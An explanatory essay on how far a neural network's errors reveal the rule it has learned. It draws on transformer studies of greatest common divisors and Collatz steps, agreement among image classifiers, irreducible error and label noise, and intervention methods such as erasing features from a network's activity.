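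The number of correct divisors rose in steps during training. Charton tested the networks after every epoch (300,000 examples). The base-30 network started with 17 correct divisors. Around epoch 50 it learned the divisor 25, along with 50, 75 and 100. Around epoch 220 it added 8, 24, 40 and 72, and at epoch 660 it added 27 and 54. Each step added one new power of a prime and its products with divisors the network already got right. The three rules held throughout, and only the list of correct divisors grew.

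With large bases, some networks eventually learned primes that do not divide the base. One base-1000 network predicted 13 divisors correctly after 84 epochs, and its loss then stayed flat for about a hundred more. Its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193, and by epoch 220 it predicted 22 divisors correctly. The second rule had to be amended to allow for small primes, but the other two still held.

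Another of Charton's experiments shows why the wrong answers themselves matter more than which answers are wrong. He trained networks on data in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often. At epoch 266, a base-10 network answered 1 for every pair whose greatest common divisor was not divisible by 2 or 5, such as 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11. One epoch later it answered 11 for some of these pairs and 19 for others, and the epoch after that it answered 73 for all of them. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%. Someone who recorded only whether each answer was right would have seen the correlation between the true divisor and failure reverse within 300,000 examples. The answers themselves show that the network was still sorting the pairs into the same groups and had changed only the number it gave for each group.

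When Charton trained base-1000 networks on data in which all divisors were equally common, the networks stopped giving each group a single answer. By epoch 400, one network gave 18 different answers to pairs in the same group, none of them more than 13% of the time, and the rules no longer described its behaviour.

### Loops of the wrong length

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) gives the most complete example. Its task comes from the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it, adds one and halves the result if it is odd. Starting from an odd number, the network must apply the odd step until it reaches an even number, then halve until it reaches an odd one, which is its answer. Charton's lecture slides on the study, *Mathematical Discovery*, use 11 as an example. Two odd steps lead from 11 to 17 to 26, and one halving leads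 to 13.

The calculation therefore has two loops. Let $k$ be the number of odd steps and $k'$ the number of halvings, so that 11 has $k = 2$ and $k' = 1$. An odd step turns $n + 1$ into

$$\frac{3n+1}{2} + 1 = \frac{3}{2}(n+1),$$

so $k$ of them multiply $n + 1$ by $(3/2)^k$. The answer is then

$$\kappa(n) = \frac{\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^k (n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For 11, this is (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13. The arithmetic is easy once $k$ and $k'$ are known, but they vary with the input.

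Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for every number base from 2 to 57. They gave each one about 300 million odd numbers, drawn at random from 1 to a trillion, with the correct answers, and tested it on 100,000 random numbers after every 300,000 training examples. Final accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 to 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Most of the 28 odd-base networks ended near 55%, 71% or 82%, and their accuracy jumped from one of these levels to the next during training.

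Networks at the same level got mostly the same inputs right. Given the same 100,000 numbers, the base-15 and base-17 networks were both right on 80,997 and both wrong on 16,955. They differed on about 2% of the inputs.

The last binary digits of the input separated successes from failures, whatever base the network used. When Charton and Narayanan grouped inputs by enough of these digits, a network got either more than 95% of a group right or less than 1%. All the networks learned the groups in the same order, starting with numbers that end in 001, then 1011, then 1101 and 00111.

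The base-11 network was right on 99.9% of numbers ending in 001 in binary and 96.6% of those ending in 1011, and wrong on almost all others. One whole number in eight ends in 001, and all of these are odd, so they make up 1/4 of odd numbers. Numbers ending in 1011 likewise make up 1/8 of odd numbers. A network that gets only these two groups right should score 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5%, and the base-11 network scored 37.3%.

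The binary ending of the input determines the lengths of the loops. The number of 1s at the end is $k$. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so $k = 2$. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last $k + k' + 1$ binary digits always determine both $k$ and $k'$. Numbers ending in 001, for instance, are those with $k = k' = 1$. A number that ends in 01 has the form $4m + 1$. The odd step gives $6m + 2$, and halving gives $3m + 1$. If $m$ is even, the number ends in 001 and $3m + 1$ is odd, so the halving stops there. If $m$ is odd, the number ends in 101 and the halving continues.

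Each jump in accuracy corresponds to the network telling apart inputs by one more binary digit:

| Binary digits distinguished | Newly correct loop lengths ($k$, $k'$) | Expected accuracy | Example after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 25% | Base 3: 24.8% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 37.5% | Base 11: 37.3% |
| 3 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.3% | Base 5: 55.4% |
| 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% | Base 27: 71.4% |
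| 5 | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | 82.8% | Base 9: 82.6% |

The same account explains the wrong answers. The base-27 network gave an even number for a quarter of its test inputs, although every correct answer is odd. Even numbers made up 88% of its errors, far more than the half that random guessing would produce. In about three quarters of the errors, the wrong answer was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two times the right one. In these cases, the network had done the odd steps correctly and then stopped halving too soon.

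Each network stopped halving at a predictable point. For inputs with $k = 1$, the base-27 network could handle up to three halvings. If an input needed six, the network did three and gave an answer eight times too large. The base-11 network could handle only one. For 13, the correct path is 13 → 20 → 10 → 5, so stopping after one halving gives 10. In base 11, such errors should occur whenever $k$ is 1 or 2 and $k'$ is more than 1, or for 37.5% of odd inputs. They made up 37.2% of the network's answers.

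When $k$ itself was too large, the networks mostly answered as if $k$ were the largest value they had learned, with a single halving. Such answers account for 92% of the remaining errors in base 27 and 90% in base 19, though they match the formula only approximately. Even-base networks underestimated the loops in the same way but nearly always gave an odd number, so their answers were slightly off an exact power of two. Overall, in more than 90% of the failures, the networks calculated correctly but used the wrong loop lengths.

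The pattern is less clear in the best networks, partly because they make few errors. The base-24 network made 243 mistakes on 100,000 inputs. It always failed when $k$ was 11 or more, as the account predicts. But 93% of its wrong answers were within 3% of the right one, and a wrong answer typically had about half its digits correct, at the beginning and the end.

### What else could produce these errors

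In the Collatz study, accuracy falls from above 95% to below 1% between neighbouring groups of inputs, and the wrong answers are specific numbers. If some inputs were simply harder than others, accuracy should decline gradually with difficulty, and the wrong answers should be scattered. The specific wrong answers could hardly be a coincidence, because the correct answers for the first 50 million odd numbers alone take 23.5 million different values.

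A confounder, like the owls in the dark photographs, is also unlikely. Charton and Narayanan drew their inputs at random from a very wide range, so a number's last few binary digits were practically independent of everything else about it, such as its size or its leading digits. Another property could produce the link with errors only if it also depended on those last digits. Random sampling therefore removes much of the need for an intervention here.

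The more serious rival explanation is frequency. An input has loop lengths $k$ and $k'$ with probability $1/2^{k+k'}$, so the groups that the networks learned first were also the most common. The researchers tested this explanation by retraining the networks on data in which every value of $k$ from 1 to 16 was equally common. The odd-base networks scored close to zero, and most even-base networks did about as well as before or worse, which suggests that rarity was not all that had held the networks back. The odd-base networks therefore seem unable to learn anything unless some cases are common, and the order of learning depends at least partly on the data.

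However, the frequency of inputs does not explain the details. Inputs with loop lengths (1, 2) are twice as common as those with (3, 1), yet networks learned both in the same step, as expected if they learn one binary digit at a time. Rarity can explain why a network fails on an input, but not why its answer is exactly eight times too large.

The agreement among networks is more ambiguous. Since all 56 followed the same course, the pattern might be largely a property of the Collatz problem. Charton got similar results on greatest common divisors with two older kinds of network, which also fits the view that errors reflect the data. But both readings can be true here, because the problem can determine which rule a network learns while the errors still show what that rule is.

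### What the rule leaves open

Even a rule that predicts almost every answer describes only what the network computes, and many internal procedures could compute the same thing. In the Collatz results, "ends in 001" and "has $k = k' = 1$" pick out the same numbers, so error counts cannot show whether a network detects the ending or works out the loop lengths some other way. Neither is easy in an odd base. For example, finding a number's last three binary digits from its base-11 digits requires adding up all the digits, with every second one multiplied by 3, and taking the remainder after division by 8, a kind of sum that transformers are bad at.

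Charton and Narayanan considered whether the networks first convert the input to binary. They trained new networks only to convert numbers from one base to another. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all where one base was a power or multiple of the other, and nearly all the rest stayed below 0.2%. They also trained networks to output $k$ and $k'$ instead of the final answer, which ought to be easier. The odd-base networks learned only to answer 1 and 1 every time. Charton and Narayanan write that how odd-base networks learn the binary endings "remains a mystery".

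Networks can also solve other arithmetic tasks in very different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier research on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Transformers solved it with one of two algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". Once two such networks answer every problem correctly, there are no errors left to distinguish them by.

It is also risky to infer that a network follows the textbook method just because its answers fit that method. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examined a transformer that picks out a requested digit of a number in a given base. The textbook method takes several intermediate steps, such as raising the base to a power and dividing by the result. The network was almost always right, and its internal activity represented the intermediate quantities. But the pathway the study identified as carrying information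 to the answer did not carry those quantities.

Errors can also persist long after a network has come to represent a relevant property of the input. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) studied a simpler task, a single Collatz step that halves even numbers and turns odd $n$ into $3n + 1$. The network had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. After 2,000 training steps, a probe on the encoder's activity could tell odd inputs from even ones with 99.7% accuracy, but only 38% of the network's answers were right. The network's accuracy stayed low for tens of thousands more steps.

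Gomezjurado then paired a fully trained encoder with a new decoder. The combination reached 70% accuracy after 24,000 steps, compared with 66,000 for a network trained from scratch, which suggests that the decoder was the main bottleneck. Someone could have told from the errors alone that the network was worse on odd numbers, but not that it had distinguished odd from even almost from the start.

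This rules out a common extension of the view, that a network lacks whatever information its errors suggest it is missing. It does not contradict the more careful version, which is about the rule that produces the network's answers.

### Less tidy errors

Most error patterns reveal much less about the rule a network is using than those in the Collatz study, even in arithmetic. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits and measured the error rate for each digit of the answer throughout training. People add from right to left because each carry affects the next column. The networks learned the leftmost digit first and the units last, even when the researchers had them write the answer backwards.

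Zhao and colleagues explained this order by showing that a single input digit, on its own, gives information only about the leftmost digit of the sum. The other digits become predictable once the network has some information about the carries. To check this, they replaced the thousands digit with random digits in the training data, and the networks then failed to learn the lower digits at all. This showed that the later stages in the order suggested by the errors depended on the earlier ones.

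Their other tasks show that a network can be following more than one rule at a given checkpoint. When networks learned to compare two four-digit numbers, they soon did well on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit. At around 200 training steps they temporarily got worse at these pairs, apparently because they were also learning to answer "equal" when digits match, and three of the four digits in each pair matched. In sorting tasks, networks sometimes swapped digits between two similar numbers, so that 5,293 and 5,241 might come out as 5,291 and 5,243. These errors are recognisable, but they come from partly learned rules that interfere with each other.

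The method can also work on large language models, at least for narrow tasks. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested the idea that models adding two numbers guess whether to carry by looking only one column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. At exactly 9, it depends on the columns further right, so the model has to guess. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. If all are equally common, this rule should get the first digit of the answer right

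$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%$$

of the time. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the models Gemma and Mistral got 97.1% and 94.6%, and they struggled with the sums on which the rule fails.

Errors can concentrate at a specific input property without a wrong rule causing them. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that some language models make mistakes at a particular kind of carry, which occurs in about a fifth of columns. But the mistakes were often consistent with each such carry having the same independent chance of going wrong. These models seem to have learned the correct procedure but sometimes fail to execute it. The property shows where they are prone to error, but no rule could predict which of the carries will fail.

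Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, carry this further. They gave three language models from 2025 tasks such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using about 200,000 prompts in all. Accuracy fell steeply as the tasks got longer. Instead of a wrong rule, they propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which parts of the text to use, build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

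$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

The formula fit well in almost every case, including tasks where the prompt spelled out the correct procedure, so length predicted errors very well even in models that may have been following the right rule throughout. The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between methods, and when they told it to use a specific one, its accuracy fit the formula. A strong correlation between length and errors is therefore weak evidence that a model is using a wrong rule, because the formula predicts only how often the model will fail, not what it will answer.

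Inferring the rule from errors is even harder with photographs and ordinary text. The arithmetic researchers could generate any number of random inputs and use theorems to choose which properties to examine. Nobody has a complete list of the properties of a photograph, and the ones people can measure tend to occur together. Photographs of owls, for example, are often dark. Most of these properties also vary by degree, and the link between simple image statistics and errors often weakens as training goes on. The classifier tested on dark and light photographs was not always right or always wrong on any group, so many rules would fit its errors.

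## The case that errors reflect the data more than the network

A network's mistakes reveal little about that network if almost any other network would make them too. Researchers have found something close to this in image classification, where networks of different designs tend to learn the same photographs early, learn the same ones late, and fail on the same ones at the end. A property that correlates with errors may therefore describe which photographs are hard, regardless of the features a network uses to classify them. The agreement among the 56 Collatz networks raised the same possibility for arithmetic. Language models of different designs also pass through similar phases during training, but the most detailed evidence comes from photographs.

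### A shared order of learning

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, each with its own random seed, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. After each epoch (one full pass through the training images), they measured what fraction of the copies classified each image correctly. Most of these fractions were near 0 or 1, so at any given time nearly all the copies had learned an image or nearly none had. If the copies had learned independently, most of the fractions would have been close to the average accuracy.

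Averaging the fraction of networks that classify an image correctly over all epochs gives a score for how early networks learn it. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate sets of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older design with almost twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify, then others. Networks trained on different random portions of the training set also learned the test images in almost the same order.

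*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 trained models chosen to be as different as possible, including one that sees only small patches of an image. For 46.0% of ImageNet's test images, at least 10 of the models were right, and for another 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong. Any two models could therefore differ much only on the remaining 42.5%. Meding and colleagues then showed people with no experience of machine learning pairs of images, one that networks always got right and one that they always got wrong. These people picked the easier image about 81% of the time, so they could judge difficulty without knowing anything about the networks' features.

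### Agreement among five networks

Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, tried to explain the shared order by measurable properties of the images. They usually trained five networks on the same dataset and used a strict measure of agreement. For $N$ images and $K$ networks, agreement at epoch $t$ is

$$TPa^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[f_k^{(t)}(x_n) = y_n]}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{k} \mathbb{1}[f_k^{(t)}(x_n) = y_n]},$$

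where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if network $k$ gives image $x_n$ its correct label $y_n$, and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts the images that every network gets right, and the denominator counts those that at least one gets right. If at least one network is right on 800 images and all five are right on 600 of them, agreement is 75%.

Accurate networks have to agree to some extent. With $acc_k$ for the accuracy of network $k$, the lowest possible agreement is

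$$LB = 1 - \min\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - acc_k),\ 1\right).$$

Five networks with 90% accuracy each make errors on 10% of the images. Even if no two networks miss the same image, their errors cover only half the images, so all five must agree on at least 50%. At 80% accuracy, the errors could cover every image, and this minimum drops to zero.

This bound assumes that the networks' errors overlap as little as possible, so it is easy to exceed. Pliushch and colleagues therefore also calculated a chance level, the share of images that all the networks would get right if their errors were independent. It equals the product of their accuracies, which for five networks is 59% if each is 90% accurate and 33% if each is 80% accurate. Actual agreement was higher than both the bound and the chance level. It was also about as high among networks of four different designs as among copies of the same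 design.

The two teams got different results when they randomised the labels. Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of a small set of animal pictures, so that networks could only memorise them, and found that different networks did so in different orders. Pliushch and colleagues randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and still found agreement between networks, though it grew more slowly than with the real labels. The experiments used different images, types of network and measures of agreement, so it is hard to say which result is more general. The answer matters for error correlations because if the order persists with random labels, it depends on the images themselves, as brightness and entropy do. If it disappears, an image's difficulty depends at least partly on how it compares with others that have the same label.

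### A correlation of 0.88

Pliushch and colleagues measured image complexity in several ways, including the number of distinct segments, the total strength of the edges, and entropy, which is high when the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies unpredictably. At each epoch, they averaged each property over the images that all five networks got right and compared this average with the level of agreement.

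On Pascal, a dataset of everyday scenes that may contain several objects, the correlation for entropy was 0.88 with a DenseNet. The networks agreed on plainer images first and more cluttered ones later. The average number of labelled objects in the images they agreed on rose from 1.1 to 1.4. The correlations were generally weaker with a ResNet.

The 0.88 correlation is across epochs, not images, which makes it easy to misread. Each data point pairs an epoch's level of agreement with the mean entropy of the agreed images. Both drift as training goes on, and two series that drift steadily will usually correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other.

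Suppose networks learn a million images one after another, and the average entropy rises steadily from 4.99 among the first images to 5.01 among the last. Individual images vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean entropy of the images learned so far then rises almost linearly with their number, so the correlation between the two is close to 1. But across individual images, the correlation between entropy and the order of learning is only about 0.01. The p-values that Pliushch and colleagues report have a similar problem, because the standard calculation treats epochs as independent observations.

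The 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that entropy explains much of the order in which networks learn images. It does show that the agreed images became more complex on average, but this may be partly due to the scoring. On Pascal, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about the presence or absence of every type of object. An image with several types is harder to get completely right and probably also more cluttered.

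The sign was reversed on ImageNet and on KTH-TIPS2b, a set of close-up photographs of materials, where the networks agreed first on images with higher entropy and more segments. The direction was the same on CIFAR-10, but mean entropy barely changed. Pliushch and colleagues suggest that networks rely heavily on texture, and that Pascal differs from ImageNet because its objects are less often centred and have more background.

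The reversal is better evidence for their general view than the size of the correlation is, because they used the same type of network on all these datasets. The Pascal results alone might have suggested that this type of network is biased toward plain images, and the ImageNet results alone might have suggested the opposite. However, they trained a new network on each dataset, so the networks may also have learned different features.

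### Errors that no network could avoid

Some inputs are hard because they don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ given input $x$. The best any predictor can do is to choose the most likely answer every time, which gives an error rate of

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose that in one kind of context the next word is 95% certain, and that in another it is one of four equally likely words. The lowest possible error rates are 5% and 75%. A perfect predictor tested on 500 contexts of each kind would make about 25 and 375 errors. The error rates would differ by 70 percentage points, and the phi coefficient between context type and error would be 0.71, even though the predictor has nothing left to learn. As a network keeps improving, its correlation will therefore approach 0.71 rather than zero.

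The gap may also rise and then partly fall before it reaches its final value. An untrained network with a large vocabulary is wrong nearly every time in both kinds of context, so the gap starts near zero. If the network learns the near-certain words first, its error rates may reach 5% and almost 100%, a gap of about 95 points. The gap then shrinks to 70 points as the network learns which four words are possible in the other contexts, even though it still uses everything it learned earlier.

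Surprisal has a similar floor. If the network gives the possible next words probabilities $q$, its average surprisal in a context is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty about the next word, which training cannot reduce. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the extra surprisal from the difference between the network's probabilities and the true ones, and it is zero when they match. With four equally likely words, $H(p)$ is 2 bits. In the 95% contexts, it is about 0.29 bits if only one other word is possible.

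Unpredictable outcomes can also make the errors of different models look alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as explanations. But the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and their forecasts stray from 50% independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 that they share, and each forecaster adds 0.04 of their own, so their errors have a correlation of

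$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86.$$

To allow for the floor, researchers can subtract a reference, which is an estimate of the lowest achievable error on the same inputs. If a network's error rates are 15% in the near-certain contexts and 80% in the others, subtracting the floors of 5% and 75% leaves 10 and 5 points of avoidable error, so the network has more left to learn in the contexts where it makes fewer mistakes. For surprisal, researchers subtract the reference's surprisal from the network's on every word. If the reference gives the true probabilities, the average difference estimates the avoidable part.

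Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text or photographs. A stronger model can estimate them, but if it shares a weakness with the network under study, the subtraction will hide that weakness.

Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, avoid an outside reference by using the network's own checkpoints. Their main application is medical records, in which patients with similar recorded characteristics may have different outcomes. If $P_e$ is the probability that checkpoint $e$ gives to the recorded outcome, and $\bar{P}$ is its average over $E$ checkpoints, they calculate

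$$v_{\text{al}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} P_e(1 - P_e), \qquad v_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (P_e - \bar{P})^2.$$

They interpret $v_{\text{al}}$ as uncertainty in the data and $v_{\text{ep}}$ as uncertainty due to the model. If every checkpoint gives a patient a 0.5 probability of survival, $v_{\text{ep}}$ is zero and $v_{\text{al}}$ is at its maximum of 0.25. This is reasonable if the records don't determine the outcome. But a network too weak to use the information in the records could also predict 0.5 at every checkpoint, and its failure would be counted as uncertainty in the data.

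### Wrong labels among the late errors

Other errors come from mislabelled test examples. If an annotator labelled a pigeon "owl", the correct answer "pigeon" counts as an error. Such cases are a small share of the errors early in training, but they can make up most of them later.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 test photographs have wrong labels, and the network never gives the same wrong answer as the annotator. When it misclassifies 30% of the correctly labelled photographs, it has 3,140 apparent errors, and wrong labels account for 6% of them. When that rate has fallen to 1%, it has 298 apparent errors, and wrong labels account for 67%.

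Now suppose half the photographs are dark, and the annotators mislabelled 150 dark ones and 50 light ones. At the later checkpoint, the network's apparent error rate is about 4% on dark photographs and 2% on light ones, although its real error rate is the same on both. The remaining correlation between darkness and error arises because the annotators mislabelled more of the dark photographs.

ImageNet seems to have followed this course as models improved. In their main experiments, Meding and colleagues studied networks with accuracies of about 69% and found that label errors explained only a small part of the images that every network got wrong. A year later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake by a few of the best models, whose accuracy was around 97% on a version of the test that accepts several labels per image.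 Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were actually correct, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so dismissing all the remaining mistakes as noise would have been a serious error.

Loss at successive checkpoints can help find bad labels. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a network on one set of surgical videos and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They then deliberately mislabelled parts of other videos and averaged the loss on each frame over all the checkpoints. Loss generally fell across checkpoints for correctly labelled frames but tended to stay high for mislabelled ones. A randomly chosen mislabelled frame had a higher average loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 92% of the time. Alwis and colleagues recommend using average loss only to choose frames for human review, because ambiguous images and rare stages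 of an operation also have high losses.

Wrong answer keys may also explain some of the agreement among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more. Wrong keys would produce this pattern, because models that can answer correctly would all choose the right option and be marked wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found pervasive label errors in popular tests. But after they revised fifteen of the tests to remove errors and ambiguity, the leading models still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-level maths word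 problems.

### A bias that networks share

The strongest reason to doubt that errors mainly reflect the data is that different networks may learn examples in the same order partly because they all learn in a similar way.

Hacohen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with AdaBoost, a different kind of learner that combines many simple classifiers into one. The order in which it learned the images correlated at only 0.35 with the order for neural networks. When AdaBoost worked from the internal activity of a trained network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. The same images can therefore be easy for one kind of learner and hard for another. They also built artificial datasets that networks learned successfully but in no common order, so the networks' design alone does not determine the order either.

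Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, identified one bias that networks share. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked from the most variation to the least. The leading ones typically describe broad patterns of light and dark, while later ones describe finer detail. For wide networks whose layers are all linear, Hacohen and Weinshall proved that early in training the weight on component $j$ covers a fraction of about

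$$1 - (1 - \mu L d_j)^t$$

of the distance to its best value after $t$ steps. Here $\mu$ is the size of each training step, $L$ is the number of layers and $d_j$ measures how much the images vary along component $j$. If $\mu L d_j$ is 0.1 for one component and 0.001 for another, then after 20 steps the network has covered 88% of the distance for one and 2% for the other. The labels have no effect on $d_j$, so a network learns the leading components quickly even if they are of little use for the task.

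They then removed this bias by whitening the images, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally along every component. The shared order largely disappeared in linear networks, but the effect was smaller in ordinary non-linear networks. In the non-linear case, the correlation between the orders in which two sets of networks learned the images fell by about half for the fastest-learned fifth, and by much less over all images. The bias towards leading components therefore explains a good part of the early order but leaves most of the later order unexplained.

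Hacohen and Weinshall also tested networks on images reduced to the first one or ten components. Accuracy on these images peaked after a few epochs and then declined, while accuracy on images with 100 or 1,000 components kept rising for longer. They concluded that networks rely more heavily on the leading components early in training. In this case, the learning order that all the networks shared was evidence about their features.

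Networks also differ more than their overall agreement suggests. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong, agreement between different designs often fell close to chance. Part of this drop was automatic, because they had removed the images on which the models agreed. Kwok, Anand and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024). They trained two designs, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about 40 times each and looked for the images whose difficulty differed most consistently between designs. By most of their measures of difficulty, eight such images were enough to identify the design of a new network every time. Using the eight images with the most consistent difficulty was no better than guessing.

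Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain why more capable language models make more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracies. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers. The similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder.

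Networks that make the same errors may therefore still have learned the same features. They may all misclassify the same dark photographs of pigeons because they use darkness as a shortcut for identifying owls, or because dark photographs contain less detail. Brightening the photographs might distinguish these explanations, but comparing more networks will not.

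## The case that only intervention shows reliance

Suppose three networks sort the same 1,000 photographs of owls and pigeons, and each misclassifies 200 of the 500 dark ones and 100 of the 500 light ones. The first network relies on darkness. The second relies on something that tends to appear in dark pictures. The third has trouble with dark pictures because they contain less detail. All three have the same error gap, phi coefficient and odds ratio, so a researcher cannot tell from these numbers which network relies on darkness, but can find out by changing the photographs.

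### Three networks with the same errors

Suppose 300 of the dark photographs and 100 of the light ones show owls. Every dark photograph happens to include a branch, and no light one does. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "causes".

- **The darkness network** labels every dark photograph "owl" and every light one "pigeon": darkness → answer → error.
- **The branch network** labels every photograph with a branch "owl" and the rest "pigeon". Birds sit on branches at night, so night produces both the darkness and the branch: darkness ← night → branch → answer → error.
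- **The outline network** looks only at the bird's outline, which is harder to make out at night: darkness ← night → lost detail → answer → error. Lost detail would trouble almost any network.

Errors distinguish the outline network from the other two, because it sometimes mistakes an owl in the dark for a pigeon and they never do. The darkness and branch networks give the same answer to every photograph in this collection, so no record of those answers can separate them. The conditional independence test cannot separate them either, because darkness and branches also occur together within each species.

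Three changes to the photographs separate the networks:

| Change | Darkness network | Branch network | Outline network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the dark photographs | Answers change | No change | No change |
| Paint out the branches, keeping the brightness | No change | Answers change | No change |
| Blur the light photographs | No change | No change | More errors |

Brightening the images distinguishes the darkness network from the others, and painting out the branches distinguishes the branch network from the outline network. Brightening doesn't help the outline network because it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. Blurring provides positive evidence for the lost-detail explanation, which would otherwise be supported only by the other two changes having no effect. Repeating the blurring test on other networks would show whether they also have difficulty with lost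 detail.

It is important to check how the network's answers change, as well as its errors. Brightening the 500 dark photographs changes the darkness network's answer from "owl" to "pigeon" on all of them. Its errors rise from 200 to 300, because 300 of the photographs show owls. If the photographs showed equal numbers of owls and pigeons, every answer would still change, but the error count would stay the same.

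Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same argument in general terms, using the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also limit what an intervention can establish. If changing a network's internal activity makes it refuse a request, this shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, not that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

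Probes, like error counts, can be confounded. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that seems to detect a word's part of speech but actually detects the word's frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. Researchers therefore also intervene on the network, by removing part of its activity, changing its training data or stopping a structure from forming.

### Removing a feature from the activity

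Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks with known step-by-step solutions, such as adding binary numbers. On many tasks, the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. The team probed the models for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carries in addition. Several became decodable while the loss was still flat or falling slowly, and the team called these quiet features.

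They then tested whether the networks needed these features, limiting the test to features with two possible values. A linear probe computes $w^\top x + b$ from the network's activity $x$ and answers yes or no depending on the sign. To erase the feature, the researchers replaced $x$ with the nearest point at which the probe is completely undecided:

$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

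For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the probe's total is 10. The edit moves $x$ to $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the total is zero. As a control, they erased random directions in the same network. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when the researchers erased the feature than when they erased a random direction:

| Feature erased in addition | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
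|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 41.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| Next digit of the first number | 0.0 | 92.7 | 6.4 |

Erasing the carry lowered performance on multiplication by 20.3 points. In breadth-first search, which visits a graph's nodes in order of distance from a starting node, erasing the list of nodes waiting to be visited lowered performance by 43.6 points.

The carry results are strong evidence of reliance. The second row is harder to interpret, because addition requires the next digit whatever the length of the numbers. The networks for 16-bit and 64-bit numbers could perhaps reread the digit from the input, in which case the small losses do not mean they ignored it.

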